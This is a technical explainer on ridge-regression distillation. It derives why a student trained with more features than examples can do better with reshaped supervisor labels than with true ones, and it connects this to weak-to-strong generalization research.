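# Optimal weak supervisors in ridge-regression distillation: how reshaped labels can beat true ones

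## Ridge regression, distillation and weak supervisors: the setting

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the supervisor (also called the teacher or surrogate). Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It is simple enough for theorists to calculate almost exactly how well a student will predict, given its supervisor. They can therefore solve a version of the practical problem of choosing which labels a supervisor should give so that the student predicts well.

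Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) proved in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* that true labels are usually not the best ones for training a student that has fewer examples than features.

### More features than examples

Linear regression predicts a number y, the label, from a list x of p features. The prediction is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Suppose the labels arise this way from a list of true coefficients b, plus random noise, so that y = x·b + noise. Given n examples, least squares picks the coefficients w that minimize the total squared difference between predictions and labels.

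When n is larger than p there is normally one best choice. When p is larger than n, infinitely many choices fit the labels exactly. Take a single example with two features, 3 and 1, and the label 4. The coefficients (1, 1) fit it, and so do (0, 4) and (1.2, 0.4). Something has to break the tie, and ridge regression does so by adding a penalty. It minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ·w)² + μ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and μ, the ridge penalty, sets how heavily that sum counts. A large μ pulls the coefficients towards zero. As μ itself goes to zero, the solution approaches the smallest set of coefficients that still fits every label. Statisticians call this limit ridgeless regression. In the example it gives (1.2, 0.4), whose squares add up to 1.6, against 2 for (1, 1) and 16 for (0, 4). If the true coefficients were (1, 1), the ridgeless solution has fitted the label perfectly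 and got both coefficients wrong, with too much credit for the large feature and too little for the small one.

Ridgeless regression matters because ordinary training leads to it. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model by small repeated corrections, ends at the ridgeless solution if all the coefficients start at zero. Each correction adds a combination of the training examples to w, so w stays in the space they span, which contains only one exact fit.

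The same fact limits what the student can learn. With p features, n examples span at most n dimensions. Any part of b outside those dimensions does not affect the labels, and the student's coefficients there stay at zero. Hastie and colleagues calculated that if the features vary equally in all directions, the average loss is a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of b. With 500 features and 200 examples, that is 60%. The student therefore shrinks its estimate of b even when the penalty is zero.

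### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Some real features vary more than others. Their covariance is a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. One can always rotate the axes to p perpendicular directions, called eigen-directions, along which the features are uncorrelated (and, for the Gaussian features of the theory, independent). The variance along direction i is the eigenvalue λᵢ. Rotating the axes doesn't change the labels or predictions, so the theory uses these axes throughout, and bᵢ is the true coefficient along direction i.

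The main illustration of Ildiz and colleagues has 500 feature directions, with variances λᵢ = 1/i², so the strongest has variance 1, the tenth 1/100 and the hundredth 1/10,000. The ten strongest directions hold about 94% of the total variance in the features, and the other 490, the tail, hold the rest. The tail still matters because the true coefficients grow slowly along it. The ten strongest directions account for about 79% of the variation in the noise-free label and the tail for about 21%. Two hundred examples are plenty to estimate the coefficients of the strong directions accurately, but too few to do so for most of the weak ones.

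The opposite case is an isotropic covariance, in which all the eigenvalues are equal. The student's error then depends on the length of b but not on its direction. This will turn out to be the case in which reshaping the labels gains nothing.

Linear regression is relevant to neural networks because training a very wide network may change each weight only slightly, and the network's output is then close to linear in those changes. The "features" are the sensitivities of the output to each weight, and there are far more of them than examples. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, point to evidence that the fine-tuning of large language models roughly follows the same mathematics. The steep spectrum also has a counterpart in trained networks. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) describes learned features by how fast their eigenvalues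 fall off, using power laws like the 1/i² above. As Hastie and colleagues stress, the analogy holds only while the weights hardly move. A network normally learns its features during training, whereas in the linear model they are fixed in advance, so the linear model is a more plausible stand-in for light fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

### Distillation and the weak-to-strong question

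The name distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes a way to compress large models into small ones that need less computation to run. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the ordinary labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs. Such outputs carry more information than a label. For example, a model may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still one many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. The paper also shows that if the outputs are smoothed heavily enough, matching them amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' raw scores. This is least-squares regression with the supervisor's scores in place of the labels.

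In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the usual arrangement in distillation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they asked whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model, at about the level of GPT-2 (2019), on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor, and on language tasks it typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap.

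Later work has raised these numbers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment with small open models in which two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and a group of Claude agents then reached 97% after five more days. In all these results, 100% is the performance of a student trained on true labels, but in the regression model a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can exceed it.

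### The two-stage model

The model of Ildiz and colleagues has two stages. The first produces a supervisor, a list of coefficients b_s. In the fuller version, b_s comes from a regression on a separate set of noisy examples, but in the central result b_s is given and can take any value.

In the second stage, n fresh inputs arrive, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance described above. Each gets the label x·b_s plus noise of variance σ². The student runs ridgeless regression on these n pairs and ends up with coefficients w. Its score is the excess risk, meaning the expected squared error on new data whose labels come from b, minus the noise that no model could predict:

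R(w) = E(y − x·w)² − σ² = Σᵢ λᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ)²

An error in a coefficient costs more along a strong direction than along a weak one, in proportion to λᵢ.

The student trains towards b_s, but the excess risk measures its distance from b. The best supervisor is therefore the b_s that brings w closest to b. Because ridgeless regression distorts whatever it learns from, this b_s need not be b itself.

One popular explanation of why distillation works is that it removes noise, since a real supervisor's outputs are usually cleaner than human labels. The two-stage model rules this out by giving the supervisor's labels as much noise as the true ones. The number of examples and the learning rule are also the same, so any gain for the student must come from the difference between b_s and b.

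Ildiz and colleagues also use "weak" in a narrow sense. A supervisor is weak when it uses fewer features than the student, which amounts to setting some entries of b_s to zero. The word doesn't refer to size or skill, because the supervisor is only a list of coefficients.

### Three comparisons under one name

People use "weak-to-strong" for claims about three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

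| Comparison | What it asks | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Student against supervisor | Does the student predict better than the model that labelled its data? | Is R(w) below R(b_s)? |
| Student against true-label student | Does it predict better than the same student trained on n labels from b? | Is R(w) below the true-label student's risk? |
| Supervisor against truth | How wrong is the supervisor itself? | How large is R(b_s) = Σᵢ λᵢ (b_s,ᵢ − bᵢ)²? |

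A student can beat true-label training without beating its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is the truth, b_s = b. Its error is zero, and its student is the true-label student, which does worse than the supervisor because n examples cannot recover p coefficients. If b_s moves a very small distance from b in the direction that helps the student, the supervisor becomes slightly wrong and its student becomes slightly better than the true-label student, but the student is still worse than the supervisor. It therefore doesn't show weak-to-strong generalization in the sense of Burns and colleagues, whose GPT-4 student beat its supervisor but stayed below the ceiling set by true-label training.

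The supervisor's accuracy also doesn't determine how good its student will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the supervisors' large error lies outside the range of functions that the student can represent, in which case the student cannot copy it. Li and Cai also prove that, for a student with several supervisors, beating its own combined labels, beating the best single supervisor and matching the student trained on clean labels are three results, none of which implies another.

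Much of the theory since 2023 compares the student with its supervisor. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study networks in which only the last layer learns. A much wider student that stops training early can reduce its error to roughly the square of the supervisor's, which is a large improvement when the error is small, and no student in their setting can do better. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, drop the early stopping and use ridgeless regression in both stages. Their student outperforms its supervisor only when the number of supervisor-labelled examples falls in a middle range, because too few examples provide too little signal and too many pass on the supervisor's noise. In both papers the student outperforms the supervisor by filtering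 out some of its mistakes.

Wu and colleagues define weak-to-strong generalization as a student having lower risk than its supervisor. They use a separate measure, a ratio, to compare training on true labels with training on a supervisor's labels.

The central result of Ildiz and colleagues is that a ridgeless student can have lower excess risk when trained on n labels from the best supervisor than on n equally noisy labels from the true coefficients. This happens when the student has fewer examples than features and the features vary more along some directions than others. The best supervisor amplifies the true coefficients along the higher-variance directions and shrinks them along the lower-variance ones.

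Both conditions are necessary, because no supervisor improves on b if the covariance is isotropic or if there are more examples than features. The result describes which labels would be best but doesn't show how to get them from data alone, since exaggerating b in the right places requires knowing b.

The evidence is strong for regression and much weaker outside it. In simulations with 500 features, the measured risks matched the predicted ones. Ildiz and colleagues also tried image classification, fine-tuning ResNet-50, a standard pretrained network, on labels from three much smaller networks. Every student beat its supervisor, but none beat the student trained on true labels. Their explanation is that the small networks did not select features in the way the theory requires. That may be right, but the supervisors differed only in size, so the results don't distinguish it from other explanations.

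## What a student makes of its labels when examples are few

A ridgeless student with more features than examples fits its labels perfectly but still learns the wrong coefficients, even when the labels carry no noise. On average, it shrinks all of its supervisor's coefficients, most strongly in the directions where the features vary least. Its coefficients also vary from one training set to the next. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance and the number of examples determine the shrinkage, while how much the coefficients vary also depends on the labels.

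### Shrinkage and leakage

The earlier case of one example with two features, 3 and 1, shows both errors. Suppose the supervisor's coefficients are (0, 1), so that only the small feature matters. The label is then 1, and the student learns the smallest coefficients that fit it, (0.3, 0.1). It keeps a tenth of the coefficient it should have learned and wrongly gives 0.3 to the other feature. If the supervisor's coefficients are (1, 0) instead, the label is 3 and the student learns (0.9, 0.3), which keeps nine tenths of the correct coefficient.

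If the features are symmetric around zero, the example is just as likely to have features 3 and −1. With the supervisor (0, 1), the label is then −1 and the student learns (−0.3, 0.1). The student still keeps a tenth of the supervisor's second coefficient, but the leak into the first has changed sign. Over many training sets the leaks cancel out, so the student's average coefficients are a shrunken copy of the supervisor's. In any single training set, the leaks move the student's coefficients away from that average.

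The two kept fractions, 0.9 and 0.1, add up to 1, the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that the kept fractions in ridgeless regression add up to exactly n for every training set. When the labels are noise-free, the student's coefficients are the projection of b_s onto the space that the n examples span. The kept fractions are the diagonal entries of the projection matrix, which always add up to the dimension of that space, n.

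Simon and colleagues call the average kept fraction along direction i its learnability, written here as sᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. An extra example can only raise it, and extra variance along another direction can only lower it. Total learnability across directions is limited to n, so the directions compete for it, and no choice of features lets the student learn everything well. Simon and colleagues tested this rule on a small task with ten points on a circle and ten patterns to learn. The learnabilities added up to exactly n for kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a long and possibly infinite list of features, and to approximately n for wide neural networks.

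### The effective penalty

To find out how the directions divide the budget, Simon and colleagues consider what happens when one direction is taken out and put back. The algebra shows that the fraction kept along direction i is exactly λᵢ/(λᵢ + 1/aᵢ). Here aᵢ = zᵢᵀK⁻¹zᵢ, where zᵢ lists the n examples' values along direction i, rescaled to variance 1, and K is the n-by-n table of products between examples, computed without direction i. When there are many examples and many Gaussian features, aᵢ is almost the same number for every direction and every training set. One constant τ can then stand in for all the 1/aᵢ:

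sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)

The budget determines τ, because the learnabilities have to add up to n:

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)

Every term on the right falls as τ rises, so only one value of τ satisfies the equation. The student learns half of the coefficient along a direction whose variance equals τ, nearly all of it along directions with variance much larger than τ, and almost none of it along directions with variance much smaller than τ.

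This constant is the effective penalty. A student with unlimited examples and an explicit ridge penalty of τ would minimise Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − b_s,ᵢ)² + τ Σᵢ wᵢ². Setting the derivative to zero gives wᵢ = b_s,ᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), the same shrinkage. So a shortage of examples affects the average student in the same way as a penalty that nobody imposed. (If the student also has an explicit penalty μ, τ is larger, and the formulas for sᵢ and for the risk keep their form.)

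### The running example

The example used here and in later sections has only two levels of variance, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The student has 100 examples and 350 feature directions, of which 50 are strong, with variance 16, and 300 are weak, with variance 1. A spectrum like this arises when many measured features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, a model that Hastie and colleagues also analyse.

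The labels have no noise. Direction i contributes λᵢbᵢ², its signal energy, to their variance. The strong directions have a total signal energy of 1 and the weak ones 0.5. How the directions within a group share this energy doesn't affect the risk.

The effective penalty is τ = 4, so each strong direction has learnability 16/20 = 0.8 and each weak one has 1/5 = 0.2. Together they add up to the full budget, 50 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.2 = 100. The weak directions account for 60 of the 100 units, although the student learns only a fifth of each.

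The weak directions also explain why the student shrinks the strong ones. Each example has its own chance pattern of values along the 300 weak directions, and the student can use this pattern to fit part of that example's label. This leaves less of the label to be fitted by the strong directions. An older line of theory treats the weak directions as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, point out that this gives the risk only up to unspecified constant factors. In the running example, the 300 weak directions would amount to a penalty of 300/100 = 3, which would make the effective penalty on the strong directions about 4.9, whereas the true value is 4. Treating the weak directions as a penalty is the right idea, but the result is about a fifth too high because 300 directions are too few to act evenly on all 100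 examples.

### The risk formula

The student's coefficient along direction i is sᵢb_s,ᵢ on average, plus scatter with mean zero. Its excess risk therefore splits into two parts:

R = Σᵢ λᵢ(sᵢb_s,ᵢ − bᵢ)² + Σᵢ λᵢ Var(wᵢ)

The first sum is the distortion, and the second is the scatter. The distortion is the systematic gap between the shrunken labels and the truth, which would remain even if we averaged the student over infinitely many training sets of the same size.

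The size of the scatter depends on how badly the student predicts its own supervisor. Let E be its mean squared error on new labels from the supervisor, including their noise. Simon and colleagues calculate that direction i contributes sᵢ²E/n to the scatter. Over all directions this comes to ΩE, where

Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ²

But the scatter is itself one of the reasons why the student mispredicts its supervisor, so E appears on both sides of its own equation:

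E = σ² + Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − sᵢ)²b_s,ᵢ² + ΩE

On the right are the label noise, the part of the supervisor that the student fails to learn on average, and the scatter. Solving for E divides the sum of the noise and the unlearned part by 1 − Ω. The excess risk is then

R = Σᵢ λᵢ(sᵢb_s,ᵢ − bᵢ)² + [Ω/(1 − Ω)] × [σ² + Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − sᵢ)²b_s,ᵢ²]

Ildiz and colleagues arrive at the same formula by a different route. (A reader who checks their appendix will find that one intermediate line drops a factor of p/n. Their later formulas include it.)

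The noise and the unlearned part of the supervisor appear together in the last bracket, and both harm the student in the same way. A ridgeless student has to fit every label exactly. If a label contains a contribution from a direction that the student can hardly learn, the student fits that contribution with whatever coefficients work on the training examples, just as it would fit random noise. The student can therefore overfit even when its labels contain no noise.

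The true coefficients b appear only in the distortion, and the scatter depends on b_s. This separation makes it possible to choose labels that lower the risk.

Since the learnabilities add up to n, Ω equals Σsᵢ² / Σsᵢ. This is the average learnability, with each direction weighted by its share of the budget. In the running example, Ω is (40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.2)/100 = 0.44. Its minimum is n/p, reached when all eigenvalues are equal. As the student comes closer to learning n directions completely and the rest not at all, Ω approaches 1 and the scatter grows without limit. Simon and colleagues describe this extreme as a kind of overconfidence, since the student behaves as if the truth lay entirely within those n directions. They interpret 1/(1 − Ω) as the test error of a student trained on pure noise of variance 1. In the running example this is 1.79, so the student adds 79% to the error that the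 noise alone would cause.

In the isotropic case, with 500 features of equal variance and 200 noise-free examples, sᵢ and Ω are both 0.4. If the student learns from true labels, the distortion is 0.6² = 36% of the signal energy, and the scatter is (0.4/0.6) × 36% = 24%. The total is 60%, which matches the loss that Hastie and colleagues calculated by a separate argument.

### The same noise for every supervisor

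The label noise has the same variance σ² for every supervisor and adds σ²Ω/(1 − Ω) to the risk, whatever the values of b and b_s. This term therefore cancels from the difference between two students' risks. If reshaped labels lower the risk, they lower it by the same amount at every noise level, although the proportional gain is smaller when the noise is large.

This convention favors true labels, since a real supervisor can give x·b_s without noise. If the true labels in the running example had noise of variance 0.5, a noiseless supervisor would lower its student's risk by 0.5 × 0.44/0.56 = 0.39 before any reshaping. A supervisor that gave x·b exactly would produce the same reduction, so it does not depend on the shape of b_s.

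### What true labels cost

If the supervisor is the truth, b_s = b, the two parts of the formula combine into one fraction:

R = [σ²Ω + Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − sᵢ)²bᵢ²]/(1 − Ω)

This is the true-label student's risk, and the later sections measure every other supervisor against it. The calculation for the running example follows.

| | 50 strong directions | 300 weak directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal energy | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
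| Learnability of each direction | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Distortion | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| Scatter caused | 0.031 | 0.251 | 0.283 |
| Excess risk | 0.071 | 0.571 | 0.643 |

A model that always predicted zero would have a risk of 1.5, so the student has learned a good deal. Eight ninths of the student's risk comes from the weak directions, which hold only a third of the signal energy.

Along a weak direction, the student's risk is 0.64/0.56 = 1.14 times the direction's signal energy, which is more than if the student ignored the direction. If the labels contained nothing from the weak directions, the student would miss all of their signal energy, adding 0.5 to the risk, but those directions would cause no scatter. With true labels, they add 0.571. Per unit of signal energy, learning a fifth of a weak coefficient reduces the distortion from 1 to 0.64, but the unlearned four fifths add 0.50 in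 scatter, more than the 0.36 reduction in distortion.

True information about weak directions mainly disturbs what the student learns about strong ones. Each direction's part of the scatter is proportional to sᵢ², so 32/44, or 73%, of it falls on the coefficients of the strong directions. Similarly, in the two-feature example, a supervisor that used only the small feature led the student to give the large feature a coefficient of 0.3 and the small one 0.1.

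### How far the formula holds

Simon and colleagues describe their derivation of the risk as non-rigorous. Ildiz and colleagues prove a version with an error bound, their Theorem 1. Choose a constant M greater than 1. Suppose the features are Gaussian, with more features than examples, and suppose that all the eigenvalues, the noise variance and the ratio p/n lie between 1/M and M. Suppose also that b and b_s have length at most R₀, with R₀ + 1 < M. Then, for any ε up to 1/2, the probability that the student's actual excess risk differs from the formula by ε or more is at most

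C p exp(−pε⁴/C)

where C depends only on M. For a fixed M and ε, the bound goes to zero as the number of features grows.

The proof relies on Han and Xu, who describe the probability distribution of the ridgeless coefficients w. They show that any sufficiently smooth function of w takes nearly the value it would have for a ridge regression with penalty τ in a much simpler problem, where one observes each coefficient directly with some added noise. Earlier theory mostly covered only the risk measured against the coefficients that produced the labels. That is not enough for distillation, where the labels come from b_s but the student is scored against b. Han and Xu's theorem also covers the distance between w and b, so Ildiz and colleagues can apply it here.

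The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 500 features and ε = 0.1, the upper bound on the probability is about 476 even if C is only 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With C = 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 features. The conditions also cause problems for steep spectra. In the main illustration of Ildiz and colleagues, the weakest of the 500 directions has variance 1/250,000, so M must be at least 250,000, and C may be enormous. If more features follow the same pattern, the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero and no fixed M satisfies the conditions.

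The support for the formula at p = 500 therefore comes from simulation. Ildiz and colleagues computed the risk for a range of sample sizes using true labels, labels from the best supervisor, and labels from the best supervisor that only keeps or drops true coefficients. The simulated risks lay on the predicted curves in all three cases. This is good evidence because it directly tests the mismatch between b_s and b on a spectrum that the theorem barely covers, but it comes from simulated Gaussian features with one pattern of eigenvalues.

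Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the running example either, because it requires noise variance of at least 1/M and the example has no noise. This matters little, because adding noise of variance 1/16 would bring the example under the theorem, with M = 16, and raise every student's risk by the same 0.05. For the true-label student, Hastie and colleagues prove a similar result with no lower limit on the noise.

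The remaining conditions may be stricter than necessary. In *Dimension free ridge regression*, Cheng and Montanari (2022) derive the same effective penalty and true-label risk without requiring p to be comparable to n or the smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero. They argue that spectra with very small eigenvalues are the most important in practice, since high-dimensional data often have a low-dimensional structure. Their error bounds are also proportional to the risk, so they remain useful when the risk is small, whereas an error of 0.1 could be larger than the risk itself. However, they score the student against the coefficients that produced its labels, so their theorem covers the true-label student but doesn't directly cover one that learns from reshaped labels.

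The Gaussian assumption is harder to drop in a proof. Han and Xu extend their theorem to features built from independent components whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's. Their bound on the error probability then shrinks more slowly than p^(−1/6), too slowly to be useful in practice at ordinary sizes. The extension also holds for nearly all coefficient vectors, measured by volume, but not all. An ordinary b may well be among them, but a b_s shaped to suit the spectrum is not typical, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is included.

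The Gaussian formulas often work in practice on data that are far from Gaussian. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) replaces the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance and finds that the predicted errors agree closely with experiments on real data. It also cites several earlier studies of kernel regression that found the same at moderate sample sizes. These results make it plausible that τ, sᵢ and Ω describe real students, which is most of what the risk formula needs. But these studies, too, score the student against the source of its own labels, so they do not test a student trained on labels from one set of coefficients and scored against another.

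## The optimal supervisor: which directions it amplifies and which it shrinks

The best supervisor enlarges the true coefficient along every direction whose learnability sᵢ is above Ω and shrinks it along every direction where sᵢ is below Ω. Ω is a weighted average of the learnabilities, so unless all the eigenvalues are equal, some learnabilities are above it and others below. Minimising the risk formula gives the size of each change.

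### Minimising the risk one direction at a time

The learnabilities and Ω depend on the eigenvalues and the number of examples, but not on the labels. Changing the supervisor's coefficient along one direction therefore does not affect what the other directions contribute to the risk, so each coefficient can be chosen separately.

Write the supervisor's coefficient as gᵢbᵢ, where gᵢ is the gain, and let k = Ω/(1 − Ω). Apart from the noise term, which is the same for every supervisor, direction i contributes

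λᵢbᵢ² × [(1 − sᵢgᵢ)² + k(1 − sᵢ)²gᵢ²]

to the risk. The factor in front is the direction's signal energy. In the brackets, (1 − sᵢgᵢ)² is the distortion, and k(1 − sᵢ)²gᵢ² is the scatter that this direction's part of the labels causes in the student's coefficients.

The two errors pull the gain in opposite directions. Compensating for the student's shrinkage favours larger labels: at gᵢ = 1/sᵢ the student's average coefficient equals the true one and the distortion disappears. Limiting the scatter favours smaller labels, and at gᵢ = 0 the direction causes no scatter at all. To find the best compromise, expand the brackets:

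[sᵢ² + k(1 − sᵢ)²]gᵢ² − 2sᵢgᵢ + 1

This is a quadratic in gᵢ with a positive leading coefficient, so it has a single minimum, where its derivative is zero:

2[sᵢ² + k(1 − sᵢ)²]gᵢ − 2sᵢ = 0

Solving for the gain gives

gᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ² + k(1 − sᵢ)²)

Ildiz and colleagues state this result for the whole coefficient vector in their Proposition 1 and for each direction in their Corollary 1.

Without the second term in the denominator, the gain would be 1/sᵢ, which is full compensation. The second term reduces the gain, and it matters most where the student learns little. Engineers use a rule of the same form to sharpen blurred images, undoing the blur at frequencies that came through clearly and holding back where undoing it would mainly amplify noise. How much they should hold back depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise, but in distillation the scatter grows in proportion to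 the signal that causes it, so the signal's strength cancels out.

Each direction's gain therefore depends only on the spectrum and the sample size n. It doesn't depend on how noisy the labels are or on whether the truth, b, lies mostly in the strong or weak directions. Producing the supervisor's labels still requires knowing b.

Li and Cai find the pull towards larger labels in a more general setting, where the student can be any fixed linear rule that turns labels into predictions. If the rule shrinks what it learns, a supervisor's labels can give lower risk than clean ones, because their errors can partly cancel the shrinkage. This cancellation is impossible in general only if the rule is an orthogonal projection, which keeps some components of the labels completely and discards the rest. Their main analysis leaves out the scatter between training sets, so nothing in it stops the supervisor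 from compensating fully, and the running example shows how much that omission can matter.

### The best supervisor in the running example

The running example has 50 strong directions with learnability 0.8 and 300 weak ones with learnability 0.2. Ω is 0.44, so k is 0.786. The best gains are

0.8/(0.64 + 0.786 × 0.04) = 1.19 for the strong directions

0.2/(0.04 + 0.786 × 0.64) = 0.37 for the weak ones

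The table compares the student of this supervisor with the students of three others.

| Supervisor | Strong gain | Weak gain | Distortion | Scatter | Student's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels zero | 0 | 0 | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| Full compensation | 1.25 | 5 | 0 | 6.335 | 6.335 |
| The truth | 1 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.283 | 0.643 |
| The best supervisor | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.510 |

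Full compensation gives the student more than four times the risk of a model that always predicts zero. It makes the student correct on average, but it does so by multiplying the weak coefficients by five. The student cannot learn most of what this adds to the labels and fits it as if it were noise.

The best supervisor lowers the risk by about a fifth compared with true labels. In the strong directions, it amplifies the signal by a factor of 1.19, close to the 1.25 needed for full compensation, because the student learns these directions well and extra signal there causes little scatter. In the weak directions, it removes most of the signal. This shrinkage accounts for 0.108 of the total 0.133 reduction in risk, and amplifying the strong directions accounts for the other 0.025.

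Ildiz and colleagues attribute the improvement to mitigating the bias from the student's shrinkage. That explanation fits the strong directions, where the distortion falls from 0.040 to 0.002. But the total distortion in this example rises from 0.360 to 0.431, and the student improves because the scatter falls by much more. How much each mechanism contributes depends on which directions hold the true signal's energy, although the gains themselves do not depend on this.

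### The amplification threshold

Raising the gain along one direction by 1%, starting from true labels, shows why the threshold is Ω. Per unit of signal energy, the distortion falls by about 0.02 × sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and the scatter rises by about 0.02 × k(1 − sᵢ)². In the running example, the distortion falls by 0.0032 in both groups, since 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are equal. The scatter rises by only 0.0006 for a strong direction but by 0.0101 for a weak one. A slightly larger label therefore helps in the strong directions and hurts in the weak ones.

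Raising the gain pays whenever sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is greater than k(1 − sᵢ)². Dividing both sides by (1 − sᵢ)² gives

sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) > Ω/(1 − Ω)

which holds exactly when sᵢ > Ω. The learnability never quite reaches 1 while the student has fewer examples than features, so the division is safe. The same condition follows from the formula for the best gain: gᵢ is greater than 1 when (sᵢ − Ω)(1 − sᵢ) is positive.

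Since sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) equals λᵢ/τ, the threshold is equivalent to a variance of kτ, and the supervisor should amplify any direction whose variance is greater. In the running example, kτ is about 3.1, which is well below the strong variance of 16 and above the weak variance of 1.

A larger sample size n lowers the effective penalty τ, so more directions become learnable enough to pass the threshold for amplification. Ildiz and colleagues calculate this threshold for variances that follow a power law over an unlimited number of directions. For variances of 1/i², the supervisor should amplify roughly the first 0.64n directions, which is 127 with 200 examples and half as many with 100.

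### Why the largest gain is in the middle

It would be natural to expect the strongest directions to have the largest gains, but they hardly need any. The student already learns them almost completely, so there is almost no shrinkage to compensate for. As sᵢ approaches 1, the best gain approaches 1/sᵢ and therefore 1. At the other end of the spectrum, where sᵢ is close to zero, the gain is roughly sᵢ/k, which falls in proportion to the variance. The gain gets as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it, so a supervisor free to choose any coefficients never drops a direction entirely. (One that can only keep or drop the true coefficients should drop some, as the next section explains.)

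The largest gain lies between these extremes. To find it, divide the top and bottom of the formula by sᵢ and multiply both by 1 − Ω:

gᵢ = (1 − Ω)/(sᵢ + Ω/sᵢ − 2Ω)

The denominator is smallest when sᵢ and Ω/sᵢ are equal, that is, at sᵢ = √Ω. The gain there is

(1 + 1/√Ω)/2

With Ω = 0.44, the peak would be 1.25 at a learnability of 0.66, although no direction in the running example has that value. Shrinkage would remove about a third of such a direction's coefficient, which makes compensation worthwhile, and the student would still learn enough of the direction to keep the scatter small.

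The peak also limits how much amplification can be optimal. Ω is at least n/p, so no gain can exceed (1 + √(p/n))/2. If the student has four times as many features as examples, the optimal supervisor amplifies no coefficient by more than 1.5, whatever the spectrum. The best supervisor is therefore longer than the true coefficient vector by at most the same factor, which matters because the theorem behind the risk formula limits the length of b_s. If this supervisor meets the theorem's conditions and the formula predicts an improvement of more than 2ε, the student's actual risk is also lower, except with the small probability that the theorem allows.

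### How much each direction improves

Substituting the best gain into the brackets gives 1 − sᵢgᵢ, which is always less than 1. With the best labels, every direction therefore contributes less error than it would if both the supervisor and the student ignored it. True labels do not guarantee this. In the running example, the error from a weak direction is 1.14 times its signal energy with true labels and 0.93 times with the best ones.

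Written out in full, the smallest possible value of the brackets is

k(1 − sᵢ)²/(sᵢ² + k(1 − sᵢ)²)

With true labels the brackets equal (1 + k)(1 − sᵢ)², which is (1 − sᵢ)²/(1 − Ω). Dividing the best value by the true-label value gives the fraction of a direction's risk that remains after the reshaping:

Ω/(sᵢ² + k(1 − sᵢ)²)

The denominator can be rearranged as Ω + (sᵢ − Ω)²/(1 − Ω), so the fraction is never above 1. It equals 1 only at sᵢ = Ω, where the best gain is 1 and the supervisor leaves the true signal in that direction unchanged. The further a direction's learnability is from Ω on either side, the more the reshaping helps the student. The remaining fraction approaches Ω at the top of the spectrum, where sᵢ is close to 1, and 1 − Ω in the far tail.

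These limits follow from how the student's risk splits into scatter and distortion. The formulas of Simon and colleagues show that when the true-label student has no label noise, a fraction Ω of its risk is scatter and 1 − Ω is distortion. The same split holds for each direction's contribution. At the top of the spectrum, increasing the label very slightly removes almost all the distortion and leaves the scatter. In the far tail, the supervisor makes the label almost zero, which removes the scatter and leaves the distortion.

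In the running example, the remaining fractions are 0.66 for the strong directions and 0.81 for the weak ones. Risk in the strong directions falls by a larger proportion, from 0.071 to 0.047, but risk in the weak directions falls by a larger amount, from 0.571 to 0.463, because it starts much higher.

### The example with 500 features

The main example in Ildiz and colleagues shows all of this on a smoother spectrum, with 500 features and variances of 1/i². The signal energy of direction i is i^(−1.5), so the true coefficients grow as the fourth root of i. Their figure plots these coefficients against those of the best supervisor for a student with 200 examples. Solving the equations for this case gives Ω ≈ 0.61 and the following values.

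| Direction | Learnability | True coefficient | Best supervisor's coefficient | Gain | Fraction of risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 2.66 | 2.88 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| 84 | 0.78 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| 126 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
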